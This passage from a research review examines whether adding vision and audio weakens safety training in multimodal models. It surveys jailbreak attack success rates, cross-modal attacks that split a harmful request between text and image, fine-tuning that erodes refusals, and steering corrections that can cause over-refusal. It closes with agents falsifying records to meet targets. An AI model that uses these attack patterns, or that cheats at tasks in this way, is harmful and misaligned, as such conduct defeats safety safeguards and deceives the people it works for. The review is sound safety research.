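Pan and colleagues summarise the effect of training by how much it closed the gap to a perfect safety score. Training on HH-Harmless closed 48% of the gap on text but only 25% to 37% on the other kinds of input. Training on VLGuard closed 69% on images with text and 48% to 57% on the others. All four datasets helped most on the kind of input they contained, which they call the "diagonal effect".

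The attack success rates show more transfer between modalities than that name suggests. Neither HH-Harmless nor VLGuard contains audio, but training on HH-Harmless nearly halved the success rate of attacks that used audio, and training on VLGuard cut it by two thirds. VLGuard's image data also protected against text attacks as well as HH-Harmless did.

Some of VLGuard's apparent carry-over to other modalities may be general caution, since the vision experiments showed that training on it can make models refuse harmless images. MiniCPM-o's accuracy on a general test fell by only about one point, from 44.83% to 43.70%, which suggests that the model doesn't refuse indiscriminately, but it may still refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. The datasets also differ in content and training method, so modality alone doesn't explain the gap between the text and image rows.

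Combinations of inputs seem to be a bigger problem for MiniCPM-o than new modalities alone. Its average attack success rate on requests in a single modality (text, image, video or audio) was 17.63%, close to its rate for text. If its safety training had included too few examples with images and sound, it should have done badly on those requests too. *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) also found that interactions between modalities weaken refusals, and restored safety by adjusting models' internal states. That fits representation shift better than a shortage of safety examples.

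Pan and colleagues also tested whether safety data in the same form as the test requests would close the gap. They converted HH-Harmless and VLGuard into four forms each (text, image with text, audio with text, and all three together) and trained a separate copy of MiniCPM-o on each of the eight datasets. Models trained on data in the matching form did slightly better than models trained on the original dataset. The improvement was smallest for requests that combined all three modalities, which they conclude are inherently harder to make safe.

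If thin coverage were the main cause of these failures, training on matching data should have helped much more. But the experiment didn't test the effect of dividing a fixed number of safety examples among several kinds of input, because each copy of the model trained on one full converted dataset. Testing that would also require a copy trained on a mixture with a quarter of the examples in each form.

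These results suggest that extending safety training to a new modality takes developers a lot of work. Adding audio to a model that takes text and images creates four new combinations of input: audio alone, audio with text, audio with images, and all three together. Each would benefit from its own safety data, and the combination of all three might need the most.

### Safety training on text alone

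In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about cost. They adjusted only the language models inside two versions of LLaVA, using a method called unlearning. Besides teaching the model to refuse, it directly reduces the probability of harmful answers. In simplified notation, training minimises

$$L=-0.5\,L_{\text{harm}}+L_{\text{refuse}}+L_{\text{keep}}$$

Here $L_{\text{harm}}$ is the loss on harmful answers, and its minus sign means that training makes those answers less likely. Reducing $L_{\text{refuse}}$ makes refusals of harmful requests more likely, and $L_{\text{keep}}$ penalises changes in the answers to harmless prompts.

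Unlearning on text alone cut the attack success rate in LLaVA-1.5 from 75.69% to 7.52% on one set of prompts with images, and from 37.5% to 1.79% on another. Unlearning on image-text examples was less effective, leaving rates of 28.47% and 21.03%, and took about 15 hours, compared with just over two for text. Text unlearning hardly changed LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on questions about images, but a reward model scored its answers to ordinary text questions lower than before.

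Chakraborty and colleagues argue that every input eventually passes through the language model, so making harmful answers less likely there should work whatever form the request takes. A new modality gives these models new kinds of input, but their answers are still text. This is a good reason to expect safety training on text to transfer, especially when it acts directly on the answers.

The comparison by Chakraborty and colleagues doesn't show that image data are unnecessary, because their image-text set was small and narrow while their text set covered many kinds of harm. When they used ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a broader image-text set, LLaVA-1.5's attack success rates were 7.86% and 6.79%, not far from those after text unlearning. They say that the range of harms in the data matters more than whether the data include images.

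Lu and colleagues found a clearer limit to training on text. They cite earlier work in which such training helped only when the written part of the request was explicitly harmful, and their own results are similar. Supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 text examples reduced the success rate of attacks on LLaVA-1.5 from 46.50% to 7.78% for written requests, but only from 62.78% to 37.69% on the hardest image test. In Qwen2-Audio, it reduced the rate only from 24.06% to 21.40% on one test where the harmful subject came through the audio. They didn't test unlearning, which might have transferred better.

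Lu and colleagues created synthetic embeddings to fill this gap without collecting pictures or recordings. An embedding is the list of numbers that an encoder produces from an image or a sound. For each harmful text example, they removed the harmful subject from the question and searched for an embedding that the model would describe as that subject. The embedding didn't have to correspond to anything a person could see or hear. They then trained the model to give the original safe answer when it received the reworded question and the embedding together.

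The next table compares this method with training on the original text examples. The figures are attack success rates averaged over one text-only test and three tests with the other modality.

| Training | LLaVA-1.5 (images) | Qwen2-VL (video) | Qwen2-Audio (audio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 41.7% | 52.71% | 20.18% |
| Fine-tuning, text | 13.33% | 8.65% | 11.93% |
| Fine-tuning, synthetic embeddings | 1.93% | 0.34% | 2.26% |
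| DPO, text | 24.87% | 8.28% | 16.4% |
| DPO, synthetic embeddings | 9.95% | 3.56% | 4.90% |

This is the best evidence here that coverage matters in its own right. The two methods used the same number of examples, with the same 2,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, so the amount and share of safety data stayed the same. Only one method included the other modality in its examples, and safety improved in all three models with that method.

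The results also indicate that at least some safety examples can cover text and a new modality at once, so covering the new modality need not take examples away from text. With fine-tuning, the models trained on synthetic embeddings were slightly safer on text-only requests than those trained on the original text. In LLaVA-1.5, for example, the attack success rate on those requests was 4.09% with embeddings and 7.78% with text.

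The near-zero rates probably overstate the benefit, because the reworded training questions closely resemble the test questions. A model could learn to refuse that wording without recognising harm in other images or sounds. Lu and colleagues give two different starting rates for Qwen2-VL on the same kind of video test, 20.18% and 64.42%, so the size of its improvement is uncertain. Fine-tuning on the embeddings reduced the audio model's general ability, while DPO largely preserved it but gave somewhat weaker protection.

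There is also some evidence of transfer in the other direction. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) describes a guard model, a separate classifier that checks requests and answers for harm. The model was more accurate on four text-only tests than the best guard built for text, despite having no text-only training data. But classifying harm may transfer more easily than refusal in a chat model, because a classifier doesn't have to stay helpful while refusing.

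If synthetic embeddings work as well in other models, a developer could extend safety training to a new modality by computing embeddings instead of collecting new data. Each image embedding took about 24 seconds on one graphics card and each audio embedding about 12, so 3,000 examples would take roughly 20 hours for images and 10 for audio. The developer would probably have to repeat the search for each new model, since each embedding depends on how that model processes it.

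Text-only training may also do less damage to general ability. In *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, safety training on text reduced general performance by about 1% on average, while training on VLGuard reduced it by up to 17.11%, with larger losses on tasks that involved more images. Another option is to reuse what the model learned from text without further training. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* reports doing this in five multimodal models by adjusting their internal states as they began to answer. The adjustment needed no multimodal safety data, but without a correction for differences between modalities, it also led the models to refuse safe inputs.

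## Measurements inside the model: gradients and internal states

The experiments so far mostly measured safety by how models answer, but researchers can also look inside the network. They can compare gradients to tell whether training on a new task pushes the weights against safety training. They can also compare internal states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token, to tell whether a model processes a harmful request with an image in the same way as the request in text alone.

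### Gradient conflict with harmless data

Yi and colleagues measured the cosine between the safety gradient and the task gradient while developing *SafeGrad*, their projection method. The cosine is negative when the two gradients conflict. By default, they fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples from a user, mostly sentences to label as positive or negative, and used 100 separate examples for the safety objective. The cosine was 0.02 when all the user's data were harmless, −0.05 when a quarter of the data were harmful, and −0.16 when all of them were.

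The gradient formula given earlier implies that harmless data of this kind shouldn't dilute safety training through conflict, however small the safety share. But labelling sentences has little in common with answering people's requests, so general chat data would be a harder test. Some batches could also conflict even though the average is 0.02.

Yi and colleagues also tried mixing the 100 safety examples into the 1,000 user examples, which gives a safety share of about 9%. The model gave harmful answers to 3.1% of test prompts when 5% of the user's data were harmful, and to 37.5% when 25% were. The safety share was the same both times, so the increase came from the content of the user's data. *SafeGrad* reduced the 37.5% to 4.2%. Projection may not explain all of this reduction, because the method also gives safety as much weight as the user's task and trains the model to match the original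 model's full range of predictions on harmful prompts.

### Conflict or generic drift

Fine-tuning on harmless data often makes models less safe, which is odd if such data don't conflict with safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* tested whether conflict causes the damage or whether almost any further training would do the same, which it calls generic drift. It used three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: the released model, one with extra training on 256 safety examples, and one with extra training on about 10,000. It then fully fine-tuned each version on 100 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. This took only 25 updates, from five passes in batches of 20.

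The experimenters chose the 100 examples either at random or with one of two methods for finding examples that conflict least with safety. The table gives attack success rates on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests.

| Version of Llama | Before | Random 100 | Least conflicting 100, first method | Least conflicting 100, second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 6.20% | 76.20% | 52.70% | 66.67% |
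| 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 83.00% | 54.20% | 61.82% |
| 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 63.40% | 54.55% | 70.61% |

In the best case, choosing the least conflicting examples reduced attack success substantially, from 83.0% to 54.2%, but a model that had refused everything still answered more than half the harmful requests. In one case, the chosen examples did more damage than random ones. The paper concludes that generic drift is enough to cause the collapse, and that conflict affects how severe it is.

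The first half of that conclusion seems right. The second half is less certain, because both methods only rank the examples, so even the 100 that conflict least may still conflict. The first method also ranks examples by how closely their gradients resemble those of harmful training data, and this resemblance isn't quite the same as opposing the safety gradient. Still, the result fits the earlier point that curvature can do damage without any conflict.

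The training was also unusually destructive. The released Llama's score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 68.64% to 55.01% after 100 examples and to 27.97% after 5,000, close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing. Lee and colleagues' vision training left LLaMA-2's average score on general tests unchanged. With LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, the released Llama's attack success rate was 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000. This slower loss of safety looks more like what happened during vision training.

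None of these fine-tuning runs included safety data. With full fine-tuning, attack success on the released model was 75.4% after 100 examples and 71.2% after 5,000. Using fifty times as many unrelated examples did not raise attack success, which is hard to explain if safety training fails because other data outnumbers the safety data.

### Whether the refusals are still there

The damage was easy to repair. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on 10 safety examples brought attack success back to 0% in both Llama and Qwen2.5-7B. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Even without training, making the model start its reply with an apology such as "I'm sorry" cut attack success from 85.70% to 34.85% in the version with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.60% to 2.12% in the version with 10,000.

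The paper takes this as a sign that the model still recognises harmful requests but no longer refuses them. The quick relearning does suggest that something from the safety training survived. But a model will tend to refuse harmless requests too after an apology, and ten examples of refusal might teach it to refuse in general. The experiment didn't measure how often the model refused harmless requests.

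The internal states give more direct evidence. The experimenters converted the state after each layer into the words the network would most likely output if it stopped there. In the damaged model, refusal words still gained strength through the later layers, but words that begin a compliant answer gained strength earlier and ended up stronger.

Two other measurements are less informative than they look. Copying the final layer's state from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusal words, but the network computes its next word from that state, so copying it was almost bound to copy the preference too. The refusal loss also became 11.2 times as sharp in part of the final layer, compared with 1.2 times for a loss on science questions. The experimenters computed sharpness from the gradients of the refusal text, which grow as the model becomes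 less likely to produce that text, so the sharpening may be a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

### How an image shifts the internal state

Those experiments used only text. When a model receives an image, representation shift can weaken its refusals even though its weights haven't changed. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* named this problem "safety alignment degradation" in 2024. It tested three models built on Vicuna with 1,110 harmful requests that the model could answer without the accompanying picture. Each request came with its original picture, a blank picture, a written caption instead of a picture, or no picture or caption.

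The study recorded the last layer's state at the last token of each prompt, when the model has processed the whole request and is about to answer. It then reduced these states, which are long lists of numbers, to two dimensions and plotted them. Prompts with any image, even a blank one, formed a separate cluster from prompts in text alone. The rates of unsafe answers also differed between these two groups, as the first four rows of unsafe-answer rates show.

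| Input | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request with original image | 61.53% | 31.80% | 57.09% |
| Request with blank image | 56.87% | 38.51% | 52.36% |
| Request with caption | 5.52% | 1.25% | 5.32% |
| Request alone | 1.91% | 0.68% | 4.13% |
| Original image, one correction for all prompts | 5.41% | 4.95% | 1.91% |
| Original image, separate correction for each prompt | 3.15% | 0.79% | 1.46% |

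The last two rows show the effect of correcting the internal states while the model reads the prompt. The correction is

$$h^*=h_{\text{image}}+\alpha\,(h_{\text{text}}-h_{\text{blank}})$$

where $h_{\text{image}}$ is the state for the request with its image, $h_{\text{text}}$ is the state for the request alone, and $h_{\text{blank}}$ is the state for the request with a meaningless image. The difference in brackets estimates how far the mere presence of an image has moved the state, and $\alpha$ sets how much of that movement to undo. In LLaVA 7B, this reduced unsafe answers from 61.53% to as low as 3.15% without changing any weights.

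This is an easy case for the correction. If the image is blank and $\alpha$ is 1, $h_{\text{image}}$ and $h_{\text{blank}}$ cancel out, leaving the text-only state, so the model refuses as it would for text alone. The original pictures in this test were also harmless and unnecessary, so losing some of their content wouldn't matter. LLaVA still kept most of its ability to use pictures, with its score on a science test falling only from 68.03% to about 66%. Stronger corrections made the models overcautious and less useful.

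### Weaker refusal signals in mixed inputs

*Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) looked for the point inside the network where refusals fail. It converted 520 harmful requests into 11 forms while trying to keep their meaning the same. Single-modality versions presented the words on a plain slide or as speech. Mixed versions split the request across modalities. For example, the text might ask how to make "the thing in the image" while the image contained only the word "bomb". Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused more than 90% of single-modality requests but about 75% of mixed ones. MiniCPM-o 2.6 refused about half of the mixed ones.

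To measure the refusal signal in Qwen, the study averaged the model's internal states for harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless requests in the same form. The difference is a refusal vector. For images, audio or video alone, this vector pointed in nearly the same direction as the one for text (cosines of about 0.90 to 0.97) and was 0.85 to 1.01 times as long. For mixed inputs, the cosines were 0.73 to 0.86, and the vectors were only 0.45 to 0.72 times as long as the one for text. The study attributes 88.3% of the variation in signal strength to length and 9.8% to direction.

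The signal for mixed requests rose to about 95% of its strength for text by layer 12, then dropped sharply and recovered to only about 70%. A model with too little safety training overall should also fail to refuse harmful requests that use a single image or recording, but Qwen refused most of these. However, a weaker signal, measured as a shorter vector, only means that the network represents harmful and harmless requests more similarly. That could happen because the model hasn't yet identified "the thing in the image" as a bomb, in which case the safety failure would result from a failure of understanding.

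### Removing the drift without adding refusal

A correction that directly strengthens the refusal signal is weak evidence against dilution, because it would also help if a small share of safety data had left the signal faint. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a more careful test. It estimates a refusal direction by comparing harmful text requests that a model refused with those it answered. It then estimates a drift direction by comparing 472 harmful text requests with the same requests in other forms, and removes any part of the drift that lies along the refusal direction.

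Suppose a text request scores 5 for refusal and 0 for drift, and the same request with an image scores 2 for refusal and 6 for drift. The correction lowers the drift score but doesn't change the refusal score. If the refusal score then rises in later layers, the network's own processing must have raised it.

In all three models Guo and colleagues tested, attacks succeeded more often on inputs with more drift, and the states for refused and answered requests became harder to tell apart. Reducing the drift lowered attack success. It also raised refusal scores in later layers, much more for harmful inputs than for harmless ones. Their final method uses this difference. It tries a small correction and applies a larger one if the refusal score rises enough. The table gives results before and after correction. The first two tests measure attack success, so lower is better, and OmniBench measures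 accuracy on ordinary questions.

| Model | Omni-SafetyBench | MM-SafetyBench | OmniBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 65.7% → 20.8% | 76.8% → 14.2% | 32.4% → 34.8% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 64.1% → 27.8% | 69.8% → 65.4% | 47.8% → 49.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 54.5% → 27.5% | 58.1% → 36.3% | 48.8% → 49.6% |

The improvement on Omni-SafetyBench is large, but Guo and colleagues tuned the correction on other requests from the same benchmark. On MM-SafetyBench, which they didn't use for tuning, MiniCPM-o barely improved. Drift therefore seems to explain much of the problem in the two Qwen models and perhaps less in MiniCPM-o.

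Guo and colleagues argue that a shortage of multimodal safety data can't fully explain why a model refuses a request in text but not in another form. That is fair, but drift and a shortage of data are compatible explanations. Drift describes what goes wrong inside the model, and the shortage could be why training didn't correct it. Lu and colleagues' results with synthetic embeddings suggest that suitable safety data can fix the same kind of failure.

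### When only the image reveals the danger

The corrections above work best when the model already detects that a request is harmful. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that sound harmless but become dangerous when paired with an image. Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely 98.3% of the time when the text expressed the harm, but only 53.3% of the time when the harm depended on the image. On another test set, HoliSafe, attacks on the same model succeeded 92.48% of the time with safe text and an unsafe image. They also succeeded 33.25% of the time with unsafe text and a safe image, so the model's text refusals are less dependable than they appeared in the first test.

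Xiao and colleagues read 200 of the model's failures. In 37%, the model seemed not to detect the dangerous item. In the other 63%, it responded to the item but did not treat it as a safety problem. In one case, it recognised a gun and then gave advice on swapping the gun's parts. More safety data might help with the second kind of failure, but the first looks more like a limit of the model's vision.

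Xiao and colleagues also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. Harmful words received 16.23% of the attention given to text, and harmful parts of images received 2.98% of the attention given to images. They conclude that the model pays too little attention to visual dangers. However, the percentages aren't directly comparable, because an image usually takes up many more tokens than a short question, so each part of it would get a smaller percentage anyway.

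Their correction adds a vector to the internal states at one layer, just before the layers where refusals form. The vector starts as the average state for harmful text that the model refuses, minus the average state for risky image-text requests that it answers. They then adjusted it using 300 risky examples and 217 harmless ones, with the model's weights frozen. Unsafe answers on SIUO, the test of unsafe combinations that Lee and colleagues also used, fell from 46.70% to 19.76%. On the HoliSafe requests with safe text and an unsafe image, attack success was still 64.47%, down from 92.48%.

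The vector was adjusted on examples, so this correction isn't quite training-free. But the unadjusted vector had already reduced the share of unsafe answers on SIUO to 25.14%, so most of the gain in Qwen came from differences already present in the model's internal states.

### Restored safety or a general tendency to refuse

*Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* checked for over-refusal by adding the text refusal vector to Qwen2.5-Omni's states at different strengths. The table averages the results for text combined with images, audio and video.

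| Strength of correction | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9% | 95.2% |
| 0.02 | 91.9% | 93.7% |
| 0.05 | 94.5% | 80.0% |
| 0.10 | 99.9% | 38.8% |

At the lowest strength, the model refused 13 percentage points more of the harmful requests and answered only 1.5 points fewer of the harmless ones. It must therefore already have been able to tell most harmful requests from harmless ones. At the highest strength, it refused nearly all the harmful requests and most of the harmless ones.

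The study's final method trains small add-on networks to set the strength for each input. It raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests across three models from 69.9% to 91.2%, but it still lowered the share of harmless requests that Qwen answered on one text-only set, from 85.71% to 77.17%.

Xiao and colleagues instead counted answers on SIUO that were both safe and helpful. In Qwen3-VL-8B, these rose from 38.18% to 69.88%, while safe but unhelpful answers, which would include blunt refusals, fell from about 15% to 10%. This is good evidence that the correction did more than add refusals, but every request in SIUO carries some risk, so the test doesn't measure how the model treats harmless ones. One of their checks on harmless requests, MM-Vet, is less convincing because it used the same 217 examples as the adjustment of the vector. In Gemma-3-12B, the unadjusted vector cut unsafe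 answers from 68.86% to 11.37% but lowered the MM-Vet score from 62.8 to 56.0. With the adjusted vector, the MM-Vet score was 62.3 and 23.35% of answers were unsafe, so some of the original safety gain probably came from general caution.

The evidence is thinner for drift correction. Guo and colleagues' models kept their accuracy on ordinary questions, but those questions don't sound dangerous, so they are a poor test of over-refusal. Guo and colleagues call for future work on measuring false refusals. They also compared their method with an earlier correction called ShiftDC, which reduced attack success on audio requests in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B from 56.6% to 1.0%. But ShiftDC also reduced accuracy on a test of audio understanding from 66.0% to 3.2%, so the model had mostly stopped working.

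### What recovery implies for dilution

If a correction restores a model's refusals without further training, that is evidence against both dilution and overwriting, provided the correction doesn't make the model refuse many harmless requests. The corrections to Qwen2.5-Omni and the LLaVA models probably meet this condition, at least for requests whose harm is easy to recognise. Share dilution or complete overwriting should also have weakened these models' refusals of harmful text requests.

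This reasoning applies only to the gap between text and other inputs. The 2024 study uses LLaVA's answers to text-only prompts as a measure of its backbone, but LLaVA gave those answers after vision training. A correction that makes the model as safe on image prompts as on text can't restore any text refusals that vision training had already weakened. Zong and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both found such losses, which share dilution or overwriting could still explain.

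A correction may also need very little prior safety training to work. During pretraining, models learn a good deal about which requests are harmful, so a faint tendency to refuse might be enough. Researchers could test this by applying the same correction to two models with the same vision training, one built on a safety-trained backbone and the other on a backbone without safety training. If refusals rose equally in both, recovery would be weak evidence that safety training had survived.

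## Comparisons of successive released models

Google's Gemma models come close to a natural experiment on adding vision, because Gemma 1 and 2 took only text, while Gemma 3 and 4 also take images. Mitra tested one model from each generation, using only text prompts. In the second version of the study, dated November 2026, the attack success rate was 21.3% for Gemma 1, 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4. The two models with vision were therefore the least safe and the safest of the four.

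### Gemma before and after vision

A search program adapted prompts to each model over many rounds, and a small Llama model judged the answers. An attack counted as successful if the Llama model classified the answer as harmful and not a refusal. Mitra also sent every model the same 400 harmful requests without adapting them.

| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 9 billion | 12 billion | 31 billion |
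| Takes images | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attack success, adapted prompts | 21.3% ± 3.7 | 19.0% ± 10.6 | 33.7% ± 1.3 | 12.3% ± 4.2 |
| Attack success, fixed requests | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| Adapted prompts not refused | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |

The figures for adapted prompts are averages and standard deviations over three runs of the search. All three Gemma 3 runs (32.9% to 35.2%) had higher attack success than any Gemma 2 run (9.7% to 30.6%). This is only modest evidence of a difference, because chance alone would separate the groups this completely one time in ten. There are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, and two of them put one group entirely above the other. Mitra does not claim statistical significance and attributes the lower p-values in the first version to a programming error.

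The fixed requests are better evidence that Gemma 3 was less safe. Gemma 3 gave harmful answers to about 45 of the 400 requests, an attack success rate of 11.3%, compared with about 21 for Gemma 2. If we treat the requests as independent, chance would produce a gap that large well under 1% of the time. This static test shows the rise and fall in safety that Mitra writes static tests would miss entirely.

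The judge's verdicts of harm are a weak point. A larger Llama model checked 52 answers that the first judge had scored highly, and agreed with 34 of its 46 verdicts of harm. Agreement on harm was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.15, where 1 would be perfect), although kappa tends to be low when almost every answer in a sample has the same label. The two judges agreed on 96.2% of refusals. Counting refusals alone puts the four models in the same order, so the order is more reliable than the exact rates.

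Nearly all of Gemma 3's increase came from two of the seven categories of harm. Attack success rose from 47.2% to 83.3% for cybercrime and from 16.7% to 79.6% for misinformation. It stayed close to zero for harassment and fell for copyright. If a smaller share of safety training had weakened refusals in general, we would expect them to weaken more evenly across categories, unless safety training had already been much stronger in some of them. A change in the safety data on cybercrime and misinformation would also explain the pattern.

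Besides the disrupted text representations mentioned earlier, Mitra lists three possible causes that the data can't rule out, but does not list share dilution. Gemma 3's training mix may have had some peculiarity unrelated to vision, Google may have changed its method of preference training, or the search program may have found more because the model was more capable. The fixed requests count against the last explanation, since they involved no search, but a more capable model may also write more usable answers to plain harmful requests.

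The models also differ in size. Gemma 4 has more than two and a half times as many parameters as Gemma 3, which may partly explain why it is safer. Size alone can't explain all four results, because attack success rose between the 9-billion and 12-billion models and then fell at 31 billion. Comparing models of equal size from each generation would remove the effect of size.

How much worse Gemma 3 looks also depends on which attack prompts are used. Prompts adapted to one generation succeeded only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time on another. Gemma 3 was no easier to attack with these transferred prompts than Gemma 1.

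Because every prompt was text, neither thin coverage of images nor representation shift can explain Gemma 3's result, but share dilution and overwriting both could. As Mitra points out, Gemma 4 shows that a model with vision doesn't have to be less safe. But Google may have added safety data or changed its methods for Gemma 4, so the recovery doesn't rule out vision as a cause of Gemma 3's loss of safety.

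*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes another open model family that gained vision. Compared with their predecessors, the new models improved on ToxiGen, a test of hate speech, by 11.4% at 8 billion parameters and 24.3% at 70 billion. They also improved on BBQ, a test of social bias, but neither test measures refusals of harmful requests. The 8-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 1.3% of direct harmful requests and 31.5% of jailbreaks written by people. With images, its attack success rate was 38.0%, compared with 18.0% for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 and 22.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Gaining vision evidently doesn't worsen every measure of safety, but the improvements were on the tests least relevant to whether safety training is diluted.

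### Four pairs of models that already had vision

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), of the data-services company Appen, compared two generations of four model families in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*. Professional testers wrote 363 harmful prompts, each in a text-only version and a version with an image. People rated how harmful each answer was on a five-point scale, giving 82,256 ratings.

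The table combines attack success rates from the paper's appendix with percentages calculated from its rating counts. A default refusal is a generic reply such as "I can't help with that".

| Model | Attack success, text | Attack success, images | Ratings of moderate harm or worse | Default refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 9% | 15.2% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5 | 26% | 27% | 12.7% | 0.4% |
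| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 12% | 5% | 5.7% | 12.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 19% | 8.2% | 1.4% |
| Pixtral 12B | 63% | 61% | 53.4% | 2.1% |
| Pixtral Large | 60% | 50% | 43.4% | 0.8% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 31% | 47% | 30.9% | 31.1% |
| Qwen Omni | 33% | 35% | 26.9% | 40.0% |

The paper gives the overall change in attack success as +8% for GPT, +10% for Claude, −7% for Pixtral and −5% for Qwen, but these are percentage points. GPT's rate rose from 19% to 27%, and Claude's more than doubled, from 9% to 19%. The main text and the appendix also give different rates for the older models. On text prompts, the main text puts GPT-4o at 4.3%, which would mean a sixfold rise by GPT-5, while the appendix shows a small fall from 30% to 26%. The appendix's rates are probably correct, because they closely match its counts of individual ratings.

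The rise in overall attack success rate from GPT-4o to GPT-5 depends on what counts as a successful attack. The reported rates match the share of ratings above "not at all harmful", so they include answers rated as only negligibly harmful. Ratings of mild harm rose from 4.0% for GPT-4o to 13.9% for GPT-5, but ratings of moderate harm or worse fell, so GPT-5 was safer if only those count as successful attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less safe than its predecessor on either definition.

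Ratings of mild harm are also the least reliable. Raters disagreed most often about whether an answer was harmless or mildly harmful, and their agreement was low for GPT-5 and both Claude models. Seventeen people rated the older models and twelve rated the newer ones, so part of the change could come from the panels having different thresholds for harm. Ford and colleagues accounted for differences between raters, but their statistical model of attack success didn't fully converge.

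Refusals changed much more. Default refusals made up 62.8% of GPT-4o's ratings and almost none of GPT-5's, while answers that engaged with the prompt harmlessly rose from 17.9% to 73.0%. A change this large was probably deliberate, and choosing to replace blunt refusals with answers meant to be harmless isn't dilution, even if some turn out mildly harmful. Claude's default refusals also fell sharply. Ford and colleagues attribute the Claude models' low harm scores to high refusal rates, but by their own count GPT-4o and both Qwen models refused far more often.

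The older GPT and Claude models already accepted images, so adding vision can't explain their results. Between GPT generations, attack success tripled on prompts with images but fell slightly on text prompts. This fits poorly with the idea that safety training was diluted by becoming a smaller share of all training, which should have weakened refusals of text prompts too.

Only the Qwen pair appears to add a modality, since Qwen Omni handles audio. Attack success on text prompts was nearly the same for both models, at 31% and 33%. On prompts with images, it fell from 47% to 35% according to the appendix, or from 36% to 35% according to the main text. Neither set of figures shows a loss of safety from adding audio. But Qwen Omni is less clearly a successor than GPT-5 is, because a vision model and an "omni" model may come from separate product lines.

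### GPT-4o and Show-o

An older comparison also involves the addition of audio. GPT-4V took text and images, while GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, could also hold spoken conversations. Ying and colleagues sent both models 2,000 undisguised harmful text requests in 16 categories. GPT-4o also judged the responses. By its ratings, GPT-4o was less safe than GPT-4V in 15 categories and equally safe in the other. For physical harm, the attack success rate was 24.3% for GPT-4o and 9.7% for GPT-4V.

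The result reversed when ChatGPT judged the answers, with GPT-4o safer in all 16 categories. Ying and colleagues explain that ChatGPT sometimes counted a bare apology as a successful attack, which would penalise a model that often refuses that way. They trust the GPT-4o judge more because it was given the request as well as the answer. That is a good reason, but GPT-4o isn't an ideal judge either, since it was marking its own answers.

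Ying and colleagues found that GPT-4o was mostly safer than GPT-4V against text jailbreaks. On one set of image-based attacks, GPT-4o was less safe in eight of ten categories, and they suggest that its improved ability to interpret text and images together made it more vulnerable. They also read 40 plain harmful requests aloud to GPT-4o, and none succeeded, compared with two of the same 40 in writing. This small test gives no sign that speech itself got past the refusals.

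A general weakening of safety training does not easily explain these results. It could explain why GPT-4o answered more plain requests, but it should also have made the model more vulnerable to text jailbreaks. OpenAI may have added safeguards against known jailbreaks specifically. Ying and colleagues suspect that it did, having found that widely circulated ones never succeeded on either model.

The increase in attack success is larger between Show-o and its successor, Show-o2, two open research models that can read and generate images. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *UniSAFE* that attack success rose from 15.5% to 54.1% on text requests and from 5.3% to 39.9% on requests that combined text and images. Show-o could already process images, but Show-o2 replaced its Phi-1.5 backbone with Qwen2.5, which Lee, Cho and colleagues suspect is part of the reason for the increase. A related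 model, Qwen2.5-VL, had an attack success rate of 48.7% on the same text requests.

Show-o may never have had much safety training to lose. The judges gave each answer a risk score of 0 for a refusal, 1 for a harmless answer, and 2 or 3 for a harmful one. When Show-o had to answer in text about an image, its attack success rate was zero and its average score was exactly 1.00, so it never refused. Its answers were harmless most likely because it couldn't do what the requests asked. This is the accidental safety that Röttger and colleagues described, and a more capable successor would lose it even if the safety training stayed the same.

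### Regressions with no new modality

To judge whether adding a modality makes models less safe, we need to know how often new versions become less safe anyway. Li, Fung and colleagues tested nine pairs of successive models as agents in 40 workplace scenarios. In each scenario, the agent had a performance target that it could meet by breaking a rule, for example by falsifying records. A panel of four AI models judged whether the agent had broken the rule on purpose.

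The rate of misconduct rose in four pairs and fell in five. GPT-5.1 broke the rules in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 21.2%. Grok's rate rose from 40.0% in version 4.1 to 62.8% in version 4.20. Only these two increases were too large to be explained by the choice of scenarios. The scenarios involved text and computer commands, and GPT-5.1 could already take images, so a new modality is an unlikely cause of GPT's increase. That increase, about 15 percentage points, was as large as the rise in attack success from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, though the two tests measure different things. An agent may accept a legitimate task and then cheat at it, and training on refusals may do little to prevent that.

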